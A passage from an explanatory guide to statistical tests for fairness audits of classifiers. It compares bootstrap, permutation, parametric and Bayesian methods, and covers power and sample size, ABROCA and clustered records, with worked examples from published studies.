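The bootstrap's main advantage is that it gives a range for the size of the gap. In the audit with 24 misses, Fisher's exact test gives p = 0.10, which a developer might present as evidence of no gap. The bootstrap percentile interval extends to a gap of 23.8 points, so the same data are compatible with a very large disadvantage for group B.

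The bootstrap also doesn't require the two groups to be alike. They can differ in disease prevalence, score distribution and size, and the resampled gaps still reflect each group's own noise. The bootstrap works for almost any metric, including those without a variance formula. Cherian and Candès use the bootstrap to build bounds that hold for many subgroups at once.

An audit can use both methods. Sutariya and Petersen use the studentized permutation test of DiCiccio and colleagues for p-values, and the percentile bootstrap for intervals wherever no formula is available. Because the methods differ, an interval for a gap may occasionally exclude zero when the permutation test does not reject. The auditor should decide in advance to judge significance by the test and to use the interval to describe the size of the gap.

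### Intervals from a permutation test

A permutation test can also produce a confidence interval. The auditor tests every possible value of the gap and keeps those the test does not reject, which is called inverting the test.

For a numerical outcome, such as the size of a prediction error, the auditor picks a value δ, subtracts it from every outcome in group B and runs the shuffle test on the adjusted data. If the test does not reject, δ goes into the interval. This method makes the extra assumption that group B's outcomes have the same distribution as group A's except for a constant shift. The test is exact only if subtracting the right δ gives the two groups the same distribution. The assumption fails if the groups' errors differ in spread as well as in average.

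The p-value jumps as δ changes and can cross the 5% level more than twice. *Fast Conservative Monte Carlo Confidence Intervals* (2024) points out that many published algorithms for computing the interval assume that the p-value changes smoothly and crosses that level exactly twice. It is safer to test a fine grid of δ values and report the whole range from the smallest to the largest that the test does not reject.

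A shift makes no sense for yes/no outcomes, because nobody can be 5 percentage points less missed. For a single rate, the auditor can use the odds ratio instead, which is the odds of a miss in group B divided by the odds in group A. If the odds ratio is ψ, the probability that k of the m misses fall in group B is proportional to

C(n_B, k) · C(n_A, m − k) · ψᵏ.

With ψ = 1 this is Fisher's exact test. The auditor keeps every ψ for which the observed count falls outside the lowest and highest 2.5% of the distribution. For the audit with 24 misses, the interval runs from about 0.76 to 6.1. It is exact and assumes only independent records and one miss rate per group, but it is an interval for the odds ratio, not the gap.

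The auditor can also use the studentized permutation test to build a confidence interval for the gap, by taking the observed gap plus or minus the test's cutoff times the gap's standard error. This works in large samples even if the groups are not identical, because the studentized permutation distribution approaches the standard normal even when the metrics differ. In the same audit, shuffling only the positive records gives a cutoff of 1.99 and an interval from −3.5 to 23.5 points, close to the three bootstrap intervals. The interval lacks the exact guarantee, which holds only for the test of no difference at all.

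## How does it compare with parametric and Bayesian tests?

A parametric test uses a formula instead of shuffling. It assumes that the statistic follows a known distribution, usually the normal distribution, and calculates the p-value from it. The calculation is almost instant and also gives a confidence interval, so an auditor needs a reason to choose a randomization test instead.

### The ten people again

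The standard parametric test for a gap between two rates is the two-proportion z-test, which divides the gap by its standard error. There are two common ways to estimate that standard error.

The pooled version assumes that both groups have the same miss rate and estimates it from both groups combined. In the example of the ten sick people, the classifier missed four of the ten, so the standard error is √(0.4 × 0.6 × (1/5 + 1/5)) = 0.31. The gap of 0.8 then gives z = 2.58 and a two-sided p-value of 0.010. The exact p-value is 0.048, nearly five times as large.

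The unpooled version, also called the Wald test, estimates each group's variance separately. Group A had no misses, so its estimated variance is zero. Group B contributes 0.8 × 0.2/5 = 0.032, so the standard error is 0.18 and z = 4.47. The p-value is about 8 in a million.

The pooled test is inaccurate mainly because the gap can take only five values, spaced 0.4 apart, while a normal curve is smooth. A gap of 0.8 should correspond to the area under the curve from 0.6 upward, since 0.6 is halfway between 0.4 and 0.8, but the z-test counts only the area beyond 0.8. Counting from 0.6, which is called a continuity correction, gives z = 1.94 and p = 0.053.

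The Wald test also treats group A's miss rate as if it were known exactly. Group A had no misses among five people, but this would happen 17% of the time even if its true miss rate were 30%.

With five people per group there are only 36 possible outcomes, so one can calculate exactly how often each test rejects when the miss rates are equal. The last column of the table shows the highest rejection rate over all shared miss rates, for two-sided tests at the 5% level.

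| Test | p-value for the ten people | Highest type I error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Fisher's exact test | 0.048 | 2.1% |
| Pooled z-test | 0.010 | 6.2% |
| Pooled z-test with continuity correction | 0.053 | 0.2% |
| Wald test | 0.000008 | 10.9% |

The pooled z-test does better here than its p-value for the ten people suggests. Its Type I error rate is only slightly above 5%, and it can detect gaps that Fisher's test cannot, such as three misses against none. Its p-values are still unreliable, which matters if the auditor reports them or corrects them for multiple comparisons.

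### When the normal approximation is good enough

The number of errors matters more than the number of records. With the group sizes from the simulation by DiCiccio and colleagues, about 160 positive records in group A and 40 in group B, and a miss rate of 10% in both, group B has only four expected misses. The pooled z-test then rejects a little under 5% of the time, but the Wald test rejects about 8% of the time. In about six of seven of the Wald test's false rejections, group A appears to have the higher miss rate. As with the basic bootstrap, the cause is that group B sometimes has one miss or none by chance.

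Both z-tests still avoid the problem that the plain shuffle test had in that simulation, because their formulas use each group's actual number of positive records.

A common rule of thumb accepts the normal approximation when every cell of the table has an expected count of at least five. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* is stricter and uses the Wald test only if all four observed counts are at least 30. The paper checked this threshold by varying it and counting the violations its method found in a census data set, over all subgroups and 20 random splits.

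| Smallest count at which the Wald test takes over | Violations found |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1,159 |
| 5 | 1,118 |
| 10 | 1,098 |
| 30 | 1,097 |
| 1,000 | 1,097 |

The study used a Bayesian test for small groups. Using the Wald test for tiny groups instead added about 60 findings, but the total barely changed once every count had to be at least ten. This is evidence that the two tests agree from about that point, but not that either has the right error rate, because nobody knows which gaps in real data are genuine.

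### DeLong's test for AUC gaps

For AUC, the direct parametric counterpart to the permutation test is DeLong's test. Both use the same studentized gap, but in DeLong's test the auditor compares it with a normal distribution rather than with values from shuffled data.

Suppose the AUC is 0.86 in group A with a standard error of 0.02, and 0.79 in group B with a standard error of 0.04. The standard error of the gap is √(0.0004 + 0.0016) = 0.045, so z = 1.57 and p = 0.12. The 95% confidence interval for the gap runs from about −0.02 to 0.16.

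DeLong's test is best known for comparing two models on the same patients, where the two AUCs are correlated and the formula subtracts a covariance term. Two demographic groups contain different people, so the covariance is zero. An auditor cannot compare groups with software that offers only the paired version of the test.

Unlike the plain shuffle test, DeLong's test still works when one group's scores are all far lower than the other's. But it has no exact guarantee, and it can give impossible results for very small groups. In the earlier example with three positive and four negative records, its 95% interval for the AUC runs from 0.33 to 1.17, although no AUC can exceed 1.

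### Why the two methods agree in large samples

The studentized permutation test and the matching z-test compute the same statistic from the observed data and can differ only in the cutoff they compare it with. For a two-sided test at the 5% level, the z-test always uses 1.96, and the permutation cutoff approaches that value as the groups grow.

In the audit with 16 misses among 160 positive records in group A and 8 among 40 in group B, shuffling the positive records gives a cutoff of 1.99, compared with 1.96 for the parametric test. The two tests therefore disagree only if |t| is between 1.96 and 1.99. If t is roughly normal, that happens in about one audit in 300 when the true gap is zero.

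The pooled z-test also has a permutation counterpart, in which the auditor shuffles only the positive records. The test's standard error and the standard deviation of the gap under this shuffling differ only by a factor of √(N/(N − 1)) for N positive records, so the pooled z-test is close to a normal approximation of Fisher's exact test. In the same audit, the pooled z-test gives p = 0.082, compared with 0.10 for Fisher's test, 0.077 for its mid-p version and 0.14 for the Wald test. The choice of standard error therefore changes the p-value more here than the choice between shuffling and a formula.

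When the groups are small, a z-test and its permutation counterpart can give very different p-values, as they did for the group of 12 sick people in which the classifier missed no one. An auditor can therefore run both tests to check the normal approximation. If the p-values are similar, the approximation is probably adequate. If they aren't, the z-test is the less reliable of the two.

### Bayesian intervals for small groups

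In a Bayesian analysis of a small sample, the auditor starts with a prior distribution, which describes how plausible each possible rate is before seeing the data. The auditor then updates the prior with the observed counts to get the posterior distribution. A 95% credible interval is a range that contains the true gap with 95% probability, given the prior and the data.

*Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* uses such intervals when any of four counts is below 30. It mainly tests selection rates, comparing each group with everyone else, so the four counts are the numbers of people selected and not selected, inside and outside the group.

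1. Start with a flat Dirichlet prior, which gives equal weight to every possible set of four probabilities that add up to one.
2. Add the observed counts to the prior. The posterior is then also a Dirichlet distribution, so software can sample from it directly.
3. Draw many sets of four probabilities from the posterior and calculate the gap for each.
4. Take the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of these gaps as the credible interval, and reject equality if the interval excludes zero.

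Applied to the misses among the ten sick people, this method gives an average miss rate of 1/7 for group A and 5/7 for group B. The prior acts like one extra miss and one extra detection in each group, so neither estimate is 0% or 100%. The 95% credible interval for the gap runs from about 12 to 89 points. The Wald interval runs from 45 to 115 points, although the gap cannot exceed 100. The posterior probability that group B has the lower miss rate is 1/132, or 0.8%.

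A permutation test cannot give that kind of probability, which is the more useful answer for some audits but depends on the prior. The study shows how much the prior matters by comparing intervals for subgroups of the census data, where the classifier predicts whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. The gap is the difference in percentage points between a subgroup's selection rate and everyone else's.

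| Group | People | Wald interval | Bootstrap interval | Credible interval, flat prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Girls under 18, race recorded as "Other" | 2 | −20.4 to −19.2 | −20.4 to −19.2 | −19.0 to 48.8 |
| Asian or Pacific Islander men over 65 | 12 | −27.1 to 4.1 | −20.3 to 7.3 | −17.6 to 17.6 |
| White women over 65 | 210 | −18.2 to −12.3 | −17.8 to −11.8 | −17.4 to −11.5 |
| Black people | 1,522 | −13.0 to −9.7 | −13.0 to −9.8 | −12.7 to −9.7 |

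If a group has two girls and neither is selected, the Wald interval is only 1.2 points wide, because the group's estimated variance is zero and all the width comes from everyone else. The bootstrap gives exactly the same interval, since no resample can contain a selected girl. With 12 people in the group, the bootstrap interval is shifted a few points from the Wald interval but is about as wide. With hundreds of people, all three methods agree.

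The study also tried priors based on the training data. For the group of two, the upper end of the credible interval was 48.8 points with the flat prior and between 0 and 3.7 points with the others. With so little data, the interval mostly reflects the prior, so an auditor using this method should state the prior and show the result for at least one other prior.

The study describes its credible intervals as calibrated for any sample size, but they are calibrated in the Bayesian sense, on average over rates drawn from the prior. An exact test keeps the type I error rate at or below 5% for every true rate. With five people per group, the flat-prior test happens to reject in the same cases as Fisher's two-sided test, so it also stays within that limit. But it exceeds the limit in one of the study's own examples, in which 30% of a large population gets a negative prediction and the group under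 test has ten people. The test finds the group disadvantaged if at least six of the ten get a negative prediction and, by a similar calculation, advantaged if none do. If the group's true rate is also 30%, the test wrongly finds a difference nearly 8% of the time.

The problem is worse for a group of one. If the classifier selects 10% of a large population and selects that one person, the flat-prior test declares the group advantaged. A fair classifier would fail this test 10% of the time. An exact test at the 5% level would never reject, because the smallest p-value possible with one person is 10%.

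Even so, the study makes a good case against the common alternative of calling any gap above a fixed size unfair. It trained classifiers on census data and on COMPAS, a data set about criminal defendants, and compared its tests with a fixed threshold of 10 points. The threshold flagged small groups whose intervals were too wide to support any conclusion, and it missed smaller but clearly real gaps in large groups. For one small group of defendants, the threshold's result changed between random splits of the data, while the test's result stayed the same. A permutation test would have the same advantage over a fixed threshold.

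### Why a permutation test did badly in FairTree

One recent comparison seems to show that permutation tests have far less power than parametric ones. *FairTree* (Debelak, 2026) presents a method that searches for subgroups in which a model performs worse. One version uses a permutation test and the other uses a parametric "fluctuation test" borrowed from econometrics.

The fluctuation test sorts the records by a characteristic such as age and keeps a running total of how far each prediction error lies above or below the average error. If the errors are unrelated to age, the total stays near zero. If the model underestimates young people and overestimates old ones, the total moves far from zero before returning. The test statistic is the largest distance from zero, after scaling, and its distribution in large samples is known.

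The simulations imitate a program that grades essays. True scores are whole numbers from 1 to 4, and predictions scatter around them with a standard deviation of 0.5 before rounding. The main experiment has five yes/no characteristics, only one of which is related to the errors. The predictions for one of its two equal-sized groups are shifted by δ. The method applies a Bonferroni correction, which tests each characteristic at the 1% level to keep the overall level at 5%. Each setting uses 1,000 simulated data sets, and the permutation version uses 5,000 shuffles by default.

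Both methods kept false alarms low when there was no shift. The permutation version raised one in 3.2% to 5.4% of data sets and the fluctuation version in 2.0% to 4.6%, but their power was very different.

| Records | Shift δ | Permutation version | Fluctuation version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.3 | 15.0% | 89.4% |
| 500 | 0.2 | 9.0% | 93.5% |
| 500 | 0.3 | 35.0% | 100% |
| 1,000 | 0.2 | 17.4% | 100% |

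Neither the number of shuffles nor the Bonferroni correction explains this. With 5,000 shuffles, the smallest possible p-value is about 0.0002, far below the corrected level of 0.01, and the correction applies to both versions.

The likely explanation is the test statistic. The permutation version compares the groups' average squared errors, while the fluctuation version starts from signed errors. Shifting every prediction in one group by δ moves the average signed error by δ but raises the average squared error by only δ². For δ = 0.2 and 250 people in each group, ignoring the rounding, the signed gap is 0.2 with a standard error of 0.045, or about 4.5 standard errors from zero. The squared gap is 0.04 with a standard error of 0.032, or about 1.3 standard errors. Significance at the 1% level requires about 2.6. Any reasonable test of the signed errors should therefore detect the shift well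 over nine times in ten, and any test of the squared errors about one time in ten, which is close to what Debelak observed.

A permutation test of the signed errors would have avoided most of the loss. An auditor could even run a permutation test with the fluctuation version's own statistic, the largest value of the running total.

Another simulation supports this explanation. When one group's errors were more scattered but not shifted, squared error was a suitable statistic, and the permutation version missed 6% of the problems while the fluctuation version missed 14%. When the errors were only shifted, the permutation version missed 51% and the fluctuation version missed 6%. These figures are averages over three effect sizes with 500 records.

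So the low power comes from this implementation and not from permutation testing in general. Still, an auditor who shuffles squared or absolute errors can easily miss a model that systematically underestimates one group. The permutation version was much slower, though, taking 26.4 seconds on about 9,000 census records, compared with 21.6 milliseconds for the fluctuation version. Debelak recommends the fluctuation version, with the permutation test as a possible check on small samples, where the large-sample formula might be wrong.

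### Paired tests in model evaluation

*Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (Gao, Sicilia and Shi, 2026) gives cleaner evidence on small samples, though it compares translation systems rather than demographic groups. The two systems being compared translate the same texts, so each text gives a difference between two scores. A paired z-test divides the average difference by its standard error. The matching randomization test flips the sign of each difference at random, which swaps the two systems on that text, and recomputes the average. This test requires the differences to be symmetric around zero when the systems are equally good.

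An audit of two groups can't use this design because no person belongs to both. But the comparison shows what happens when two tests use the same data and differ mainly in whether they rely on a formula.

The simulations had no true difference and used 20 to 200 texts with human scores, with 10,000 trials per setting. With human scores alone, the z-test rejected the null hypothesis at most 5.9% of the time at the 5% level, and the sign-flip test stayed close to 5%. A "prediction-powered" version of both tests adds automatic scores for 800 more texts to make the estimate more precise. This version of the z-test has to estimate more quantities from the same human scores. With 20 of them, it rejected 6.9% to 12.3% of the time, while the sign-flip test rejected 4.8% to 5.1% of the time.

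The z-test's excess errors came mostly from estimating the variances and covariance with so little data, rather than from using the normal curve. When Gao and colleagues gave the test the true values, its error rate fell to between 4.1% and 5.2%. The sign-flip test repeats the estimation after every flip, so noise in the estimates affects the real and flipped results alike. Recomputing the standard error in every shuffle protects the studentized test in the same way.

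On real translation data, the z-test had more power than the sign-flip test, especially with few human scores. Part of that advantage may come from the z-test's higher rate of false rejections, so the higher power is weak evidence for preferring it in small samples.

### Optimal-transport tests

Another family of parametric tests measures how far the data are from being fair. *A Statistical Test for Probabilistic Fairness* (Taskesen, Blanchet and colleagues, 2020) does this with optimal transport, a branch of mathematics that studies how to turn one distribution into another with the least total change. The test calculates the smallest change to people's features, such as income or test results, that would make the classifier satisfy a fairness criterion on the test data. Group membership and true labels stay fixed. If this change is large compared with what chance would produce, the test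 rejects the hypothesis that the classifier is fair.

Their version covers logistic classifiers and a relaxed criterion that compares average scores instead of decisions. *Testing Group Fairness via Optimal Transport Projections* (Si, Murthy and colleagues, 2021) extends the idea to the decisions themselves. The smallest changes then involve people close to the decision boundary, because a slight shift in their features reverses the prediction. The statistic is the total size of these changes, and its large-sample distribution is that of a weighted sum of chi-squared variables.

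The two criteria can give different results. If training shrinks a logistic classifier's scores toward 0.5, the groups' average scores become nearly the same and the classifier tends to pass the relaxed test, even though its decisions have not changed.

The main attraction of optimal-transport tests is that one test can cover several equalities, such as the two that make up equalized odds. They also identify the people whose predictions would have to change to satisfy those equalities. The joint permutation test of equalized odds also covers several equalities at once, although Taskesen and colleagues state that permutation tests cannot be generalized in this way. It is exact for independent records, whereas the optimal-transport tests are valid only in large samples.

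The transport tests also require the auditor to know how far each person is from the decision boundary, which recorded predictions do not reveal. Yet the published experiments show little gain in detection. Si and colleagues tested an ordinary classifier for equal true positive rates on 1,000 random splits of three data sets. Their test rejected in 68.4%, 100% and 30.1% of the splits, compared with 76.1%, 100% and 35.5% for Welch's test, a standard comparison of two averages. For a classifier trained to be fairer, the two tests' rejection rates differed by at most 2.4 percentage points on every data set.

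## How much data does the test need to find a real gap?

A test with the right type I error rate can still miss most real gaps if the groups are too small. An auditor can estimate how many records the test needs before collecting any, starting from the smallest gap worth finding. The usual target is 80% power, which means the test would detect a gap of that size in four out of five audits.

### A formula for two rates

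Suppose the classifier's true miss rates are q_A and q_B, and each group has n positive records. The true gap is Δ = q_B − q_A, and the standard error of the observed gap is

SE = √( (q_A(1 − q_A) + q_B(1 − q_B)) / n ).

A two-sided test at the 5% level rejects when the observed gap is more than about 1.96 standard errors from zero. The observed gap varies around Δ in a roughly normal distribution, and a normal variable exceeds a point 0.84 standard deviations below its average 80% of the time. The test therefore has 80% power when Δ is 0.84 standard errors beyond the cutoff, or 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80 standard errors from zero. Setting Δ = 2.80 × SE and solving for n gives

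n = 7.85 × (q_A(1 − q_A) + q_B(1 − q_B)) / Δ².

To detect a gap between miss rates of 10% and 15%, the test needs 7.85 × (0.09 + 0.1275) / 0.0025, or about 683 positive records per group. If 20% of people have the disease, the auditor needs about 3,400 records per group to get that many positives. An audit of accuracy would need only about 683 records per group to find a drop from 90% to 85%, because every record counts toward accuracy.

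| True miss rates | Positive records per group | Records per group if 20% are positive |
|---|---|---|
| 10% and 20% | 197 | about 980 |
| 10% and 15% | 683 | about 3,400 |
| 10% and 12.5% | 2,504 | about 12,500 |
| 10% and 11% | 14,748 | about 74,000 |

The formula also gives the power for a fixed sample size. The audit with 160 positive records in group A and 40 in group B had observed miss rates of 10% and 20%. If those were the true rates, an audit of that size would find the gap only about 30% of the time. Group B's true miss rate would have to be about 32% for the power to reach 80%.

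The cutoff of 1.96 standard errors suits the studentized test and, with enough classification errors, the test that shuffles only positive records. Fisher's exact test is slightly more conservative and needs about 725 positive records per group for rates of 10% and 15%. Hauser and Olivares (2025) warn in *A Primer on Power and Sample Size Calculations for Randomization Inference* that standard formulas can mislead when applied to randomization tests without checking certain assumptions. For example, the plain shuffle test had less than half the predicted power in the earlier audit with 300 records in group A and 2,700 in group B.

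### The smaller group decides

When the groups have different numbers of positive records, each group adds its own term, q(1 − q)/n, to the squared standard error, and the group with fewer records usually contributes most of it. DiCiccio and colleagues likewise note that the variance of the gap shrinks in proportion to the size of the smaller group. The table keeps the miss rates at 10% in group A and 15% in group B. The middle columns split the same 1,366 positive records in different ways, and the last column gives the numbers that would restore 80% power.

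| Group B's share of positive records | Positive records, A / B | Power | Needed for 80% power, A / B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 683 / 683 | 80% | 683 / 683 |
| 20% | 1,093 / 273 | 57% | 1,884 / 471 |
| 10% | 1,229 / 137 | 35% | 3,885 / 432 |
| 5% | 1,298 / 68 | 20% | 7,888 / 415 |

Group B needs at least 400 positive records, no matter how large group A is. Extra records from group A soon add almost nothing to the test's power, so an auditor with a fixed labeling budget should spend most of it on the smaller group until the two groups have similar numbers of positive records.

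Real audits often fall far short of these numbers. Choi, Karumbaiah and Matayoshi (2026), in *Beyond "Biased or Not"*, cite a study of student models that included 831 white students and only four Native American students. They also simulated classifiers that treat two groups identically, to measure the gap that chance alone produces. In one setting, the smaller group had 10 of 1,000 records, 30% of the records were positive and the classifier had a 10% error rate. The gap in false positive rates ranged from −11.5 to 18.8 percentage points in the middle 90% of 100 simulated audits. The smaller group had only seven negative records, so one false positive moved that group's false positive rate by 14 points.

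AUC gaps varied even more. With 10 records in the smaller group, 10% of them positive, and a true AUC of 0.6 in both groups, the gap ranged from −0.56 to 0.40. That group's AUC depended on how one positive record ranked against nine negative ones. Choi, Karumbaiah and Matayoshi recommend larger groups where possible, but warn that collecting more data about marginalized people can reduce their privacy.

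### The COMPAS and Adult experiments

DiCiccio and colleagues studied sample size on two public data sets. COMPAS has 6,167 records of criminal defendants, labeled by whether the person committed a crime within two years. Adult has 48,842 records, labeled by whether the person earns more than $50,000 a year. They trained a logistic regression on each data set without using gender or race, then compared men with women.

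The first experiment varied the decision threshold from 0 to 1 and tested the gaps between groups in true and false positive rates at each step, with 1,000 shuffles per test. The test data had about 1,000 COMPAS records and 7,400 Adult records. At thresholds of 0 and 1, the classifier gives everyone the same prediction, so both gaps are zero. In between, the gaps vary with the threshold, and a gap counts as unfair only if it exceeds the 95th percentile of the gaps produced by the shuffles.

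That cutoff also changes with the threshold, because a rate near 50% varies more by chance than a rate near 0% or 100%. With 500 negative records in each group, a gap in false positive rates has to exceed about 6.2 points if the rates are near 50%, but only about 1.7 points if they are near 2%. A fixed tolerance of 5 points would be too strict in the first case and too lax in the second.

In the second experiment, the researchers varied the sample size from about 950 to 4,500 and recorded the smallest gap that was significant at any threshold. That gap shrank as the sample grew. The formula predicts the same pattern, since at a fixed threshold the standard error with 4,500 records is a little less than half what it is with 950.

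These smallest gaps make the test look more sensitive than it is. A gap that just reaches significance is about 1.96 standard errors wide, and a true gap of that size would be significant in only half of all audits. Taking the minimum over all thresholds also favors extreme thresholds, where rates are close to 0% or 100% and tiny gaps can be significant. For COMPAS, the samples came from the training data because the test set was too small.

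The paper's planning advice has a similar weakness. It suggests estimating the variance from a sample of scored records, then choosing a sample size at which the gap of interest equals two standard deviations. For miss rates of 10% and 15%, this rule gives 348 positive records per group, about half the 683 from the formula. An audit with 348 per group would miss the gap almost half the time.

### Why ABROCA is never zero

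Researchers have studied the data requirements of ABROCA, the area between two groups' ROC curves, more closely than those of most fairness metrics. Let ROC_A(x) and ROC_B(x) be the groups' true positive rates at the thresholds where their false positive rates equal x. Then

ABROCA = ∫ |ROC_A(x) − ROC_B(x)| dx, for x from 0 to 1.

Without the absolute value, the integral would be the AUC gap. When the two curves cross, the parts above and below cancel in the AUC gap but add up in ABROCA, so ABROCA is always at least as large as the absolute AUC gap. ABROCA can therefore detect a classifier that ranks one group better at strict thresholds and the other better at lenient ones. Chance differences between the curves also add up instead of canceling, which causes the bias near zero that makes bootstrap intervals for ABROCA unreliable.

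In *ABROCA Distributions For Algorithmic Bias Assessment*, Borchers and Baker measured this effect by simulation. They drew scores for negative records from a normal distribution and scores for positive records from the same distribution, shifted upward enough to give an AUC of 0.8 in both groups. The groups were the same size, and half of the records were positive. They trained a logistic regression on 80% of the records, computed ABROCA on the rest, and repeated this 1,000 times for each sample size.

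| Test records | Median ABROCA with no true difference |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.08 |
| 500 | 0.04 |
| 1,000 | 0.03 |

The medians shrink roughly in proportion to one over the square root of the sample size, so reaching a median of 0.01 would take about 6,400 test records. With 100 records, 97.5% of the simulated values were above 0.03, so an ABROCA of 0.03 from an audit that small would be unusually low even for a perfectly fair classifier. Chance values were even larger when one group or one outcome made up 90% of the data.

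### The power of a randomization test for ABROCA

No fixed ABROCA threshold can separate fair classifiers from unfair ones. *Toward Sufficient Statistical Power in Algorithmic Bias Assessment* (Borchers, 2025) instead proposes a randomization test that shuffles group labels across the whole sample. Its published p-value formula omits the 1 usually added to both the numerator and the denominator, which auditors should restore.

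Borchers estimated the test's power by simulation, which works for any metric. An auditor chooses the smallest difference that matters, simulates many data sets with that difference, runs the planned test on each one, and counts how often it rejects the null hypothesis. Borchers leaves the choice of difference to practitioners because it depends on what is at stake for the people affected. Borchers's own simulations used AUC differences from 0.02 to 0.20 and between 100 and 2,000 test records.

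With 1,000 test records split evenly between two groups, the test reached 80% power only for AUC differences of 0.10 or more. For differences of 0.05 or less, power stayed well below 80% even with 2,000 records. When one group or one outcome made up 90% of the data, power was low even for a difference of 0.10 and 2,000 records. Borchers notes that test sets in education research rarely have more than 2,000 records, so many published findings of "no bias" may come from audits that were too small to detect bias.

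Part of the difficulty is that AUC is a noisy metric. For normally distributed scores like those in the simulations, the variance formula gives the power of a test on the signed AUC gap. With 1,000 balanced records, the test has about 90% power to detect a gap between AUCs of 0.80 and 0.70, and about 40% power for 0.80 and 0.75. Reaching 80% power for the smaller gap takes about 2,600 records.

Imbalance also affects the signed test, but apparently less than it affects ABROCA. The table gives the signed test's approximate power with 2,000 records when the two groups' AUCs are 0.80 and 0.70, assuming that if the groups differ in size, the smaller one has the lower AUC.

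| Data | Power of a test on the signed AUC gap |
|---|---|
| Balanced | over 99% |
| 10% of records are positive | 80% |
| 10% of records are from one group | 75% |
| Both | 35% |

Borchers describes ABROCA's power as low in all three imbalanced cases, so an auditor who mainly wants to know whether the classifier ranks one group worse overall should test the signed gap and use ABROCA only when the curves might cross. The choice of statistic can matter as much as the number of records, as it did in FairTree.

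### Does the ABROCA test control type I error?

The published simulations do not show how much data the test needs to find a real gap. The smallest AUC difference in the power simulations was 0.02, so the null hypothesis was never true and the paper reports no type I error rate.

In this simulation design, the two groups have the same share of positive records, and their scores follow the same distributions except for the shift that sets the AUC. Groups with equal AUCs therefore have identical distributions, so the sharp null is true and the shuffle test is exact by Hoeffding's argument. Real groups can have the same ROC curve and still differ in how common the condition is or in how high their scores are, so adding a difference of zero to the simulation would not have shown how the test behaves for such groups.

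Suppose each group has 1,000 records, with 80% positive in group A and 20% in group B. Within each true label, the scores have the same distribution in both groups, so the true ROC curves are identical. By chance, the observed curves differ about 1.25 times as much as the shuffled ones, the same mismatch that made the plain shuffle test reject too often for the false negative rate at these proportions. The test would therefore reject in about 12% of audits or slightly more, however many records the auditor collects.

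Shuffling within each true label fixes the problem in this example. The fix is incomplete if one group's scores tend to be higher than the other's, because the shuffle still mixes the two groups' raw scores, as it did for AUC.

*A Permutation Test to Compare Receiver Operating Characteristic Curves* (Venkatraman, 2000) introduced a test for this situation long before ABROCA existed. The R package pROC includes it. According to the package's documentation page, *Compare two ROC curves*, the method tests whether two entire curves coincide, whereas the DeLong and bootstrap options test only the AUC. The code first replaces every score with its rank within its own group, so raising all of one group's scores by the same amount has no effect. It then shuffles the ranks between the groups, separately for positive and negative records. The statistic is an area between two curves, as in ABROCA, but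 the curves show the overall error rate at each threshold.

An auditor should read the code before relying on it for groups of different sizes. In pROC's *R/venkatraman.R*, the ranks run from 1 up to the size of the group. The best-scoring person in a group of 200 has rank 200, which is a low rank in a group of 1,800, so the shuffle again mixes scores on different scales. The code also computes the overall share of positive records by dividing by twice the size of the first group instead of the two groups' combined size, so the result can exceed one if the first group is much smaller.

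The auditor can fix both problems by replacing each score with the share of negative records in the same group that score lower, then shuffling these shares among records with the same true label and computing ABROCA as usual. If two groups have the same ROC curve, the shares have the same distribution among their positive records, whatever the raw scores or group sizes. The test is valid only in large samples, because the auditor estimates the shares from a limited number of negative records.

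### The rank graduation metric

*A Rank Graduation metric for Algorithmic fairness* (Atif and Giudici, 2026) compares how prediction errors are distributed in each group. It shows how a fairness score can mislead when one group is small, and why a test may still work in that case.

1. Calculate each record's error, the absolute difference between the predicted probability and the true label (0 or 1).
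2. Sort all records from the smallest error to the largest.
3. For each group, add up its errors along this ranking, as a share of everyone's total error. The group's curve ends at its share of the total.
4. Spread the rest of the total evenly along the ranking, so that every group's curve ends at 1.
5. Divide the area between the two groups' curves by a measure of how unequal the errors are overall, and subtract the result from 1.

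A score of 1 is meant to indicate that errors accumulate the same way in both groups. But a small group contributes little of the total error, so step 4 makes its curve almost straight, while the larger group's curve keeps most of its bend. If the groups differ only in size, the expected score is about 1 − (π_A − π_B)/2, where π_A and π_B are the larger and smaller groups' shares of the records. With a 90:10 split, a fair classifier scores about 0.6.

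Atif and Giudici simulated 5,000 records with a 10% minority, trained four classifiers and tested them on 30% of the records. Then they added random noise to the minority's predictions only. For the logistic regression, the minority's average error rose from 0.052 to 0.110, yet the model's fairness score improved from 0.59 to 0.72. The score also improved for the other three classifiers.

The permutation test corrects for group size by subtracting, at each point along the ranking, the difference between the curves that group size alone would produce. It squares the remaining differences and adds them up to get a Cramér–von Mises statistic, a standard measure of the distance between two cumulative curves. It then compares this statistic with the values from 2,000 shuffles of the group labels. The four p-values were between 0.53 and 0.79 before the researchers added noise, and all were 0.007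 or less afterward.

This is weak evidence about the test's power. The simulation used one data set, and the noise roughly doubled the minority's errors for three of the four classifiers. An auditor cannot tell from the results how often the test would find a smaller difference or reject a fair classifier.

Atif and Giudici also apply the test to 446,902 mortgage applications from New York State in 2017, where the classifiers predict whether the lender declined the loan. The test gave p = 0.0005 for all four classifiers, the smallest value possible with 2,000 shuffles. They treat this as conclusive evidence of unfairness in the data.

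The test data contain about 134,000 records, so power is not a concern here, but the test can reject its null hypothesis just because the groups have different decline rates. Lenders declined 18.4% of all applications, and 24.2% of those left after the researchers cut the majority group to the size of the minority group. These figures imply decline rates of about 17% for the majority and 31% for the minority. A classifier that gave every applicant the same 18% chance of being declined would have an average error of about 0.29 for the majority and 0.38 for the minority, and the test would reject the null hypothesis. Shuffling group labels separately among declined and approved applications would show whether the errors also differ between applicants with the same outcome.

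## What if one person contributes several records?

The tests so far assume that records are independent, but many audits have several records per person. A face recognition test set may contain dozens of photos of each person, and hospital data includes repeat visits by the same patient. A classifier that fails on one photo of a person will often fail on others, so 50 photos of one person carry less information than single photos of 50 people. Shuffling individual records ignores this, so the test can reject a true null hypothesis far too often.

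### How large the error gets

Suppose an auditor has 50 photos of each of 100 people, half of them in each group. The within-person correlation, ρ, is the correlation between the classifier's results on two photos of the same person. Each of a person's m photos has variance σ², and each pair of them adds some covariance, so the person's average has variance

σ²/m × (1 + (m − 1)ρ).

The factor in brackets is the design effect, which *Comparing dependent kappa coefficients obtained on multilevel data* also uses to describe how clustering adds uncertainty to measures of agreement. With 50 photos per person and ρ = 0.1, the design effect is 1 + 49 × 0.1 = 5.9, so the 5,000 photos provide as much information as about 850 independent ones.

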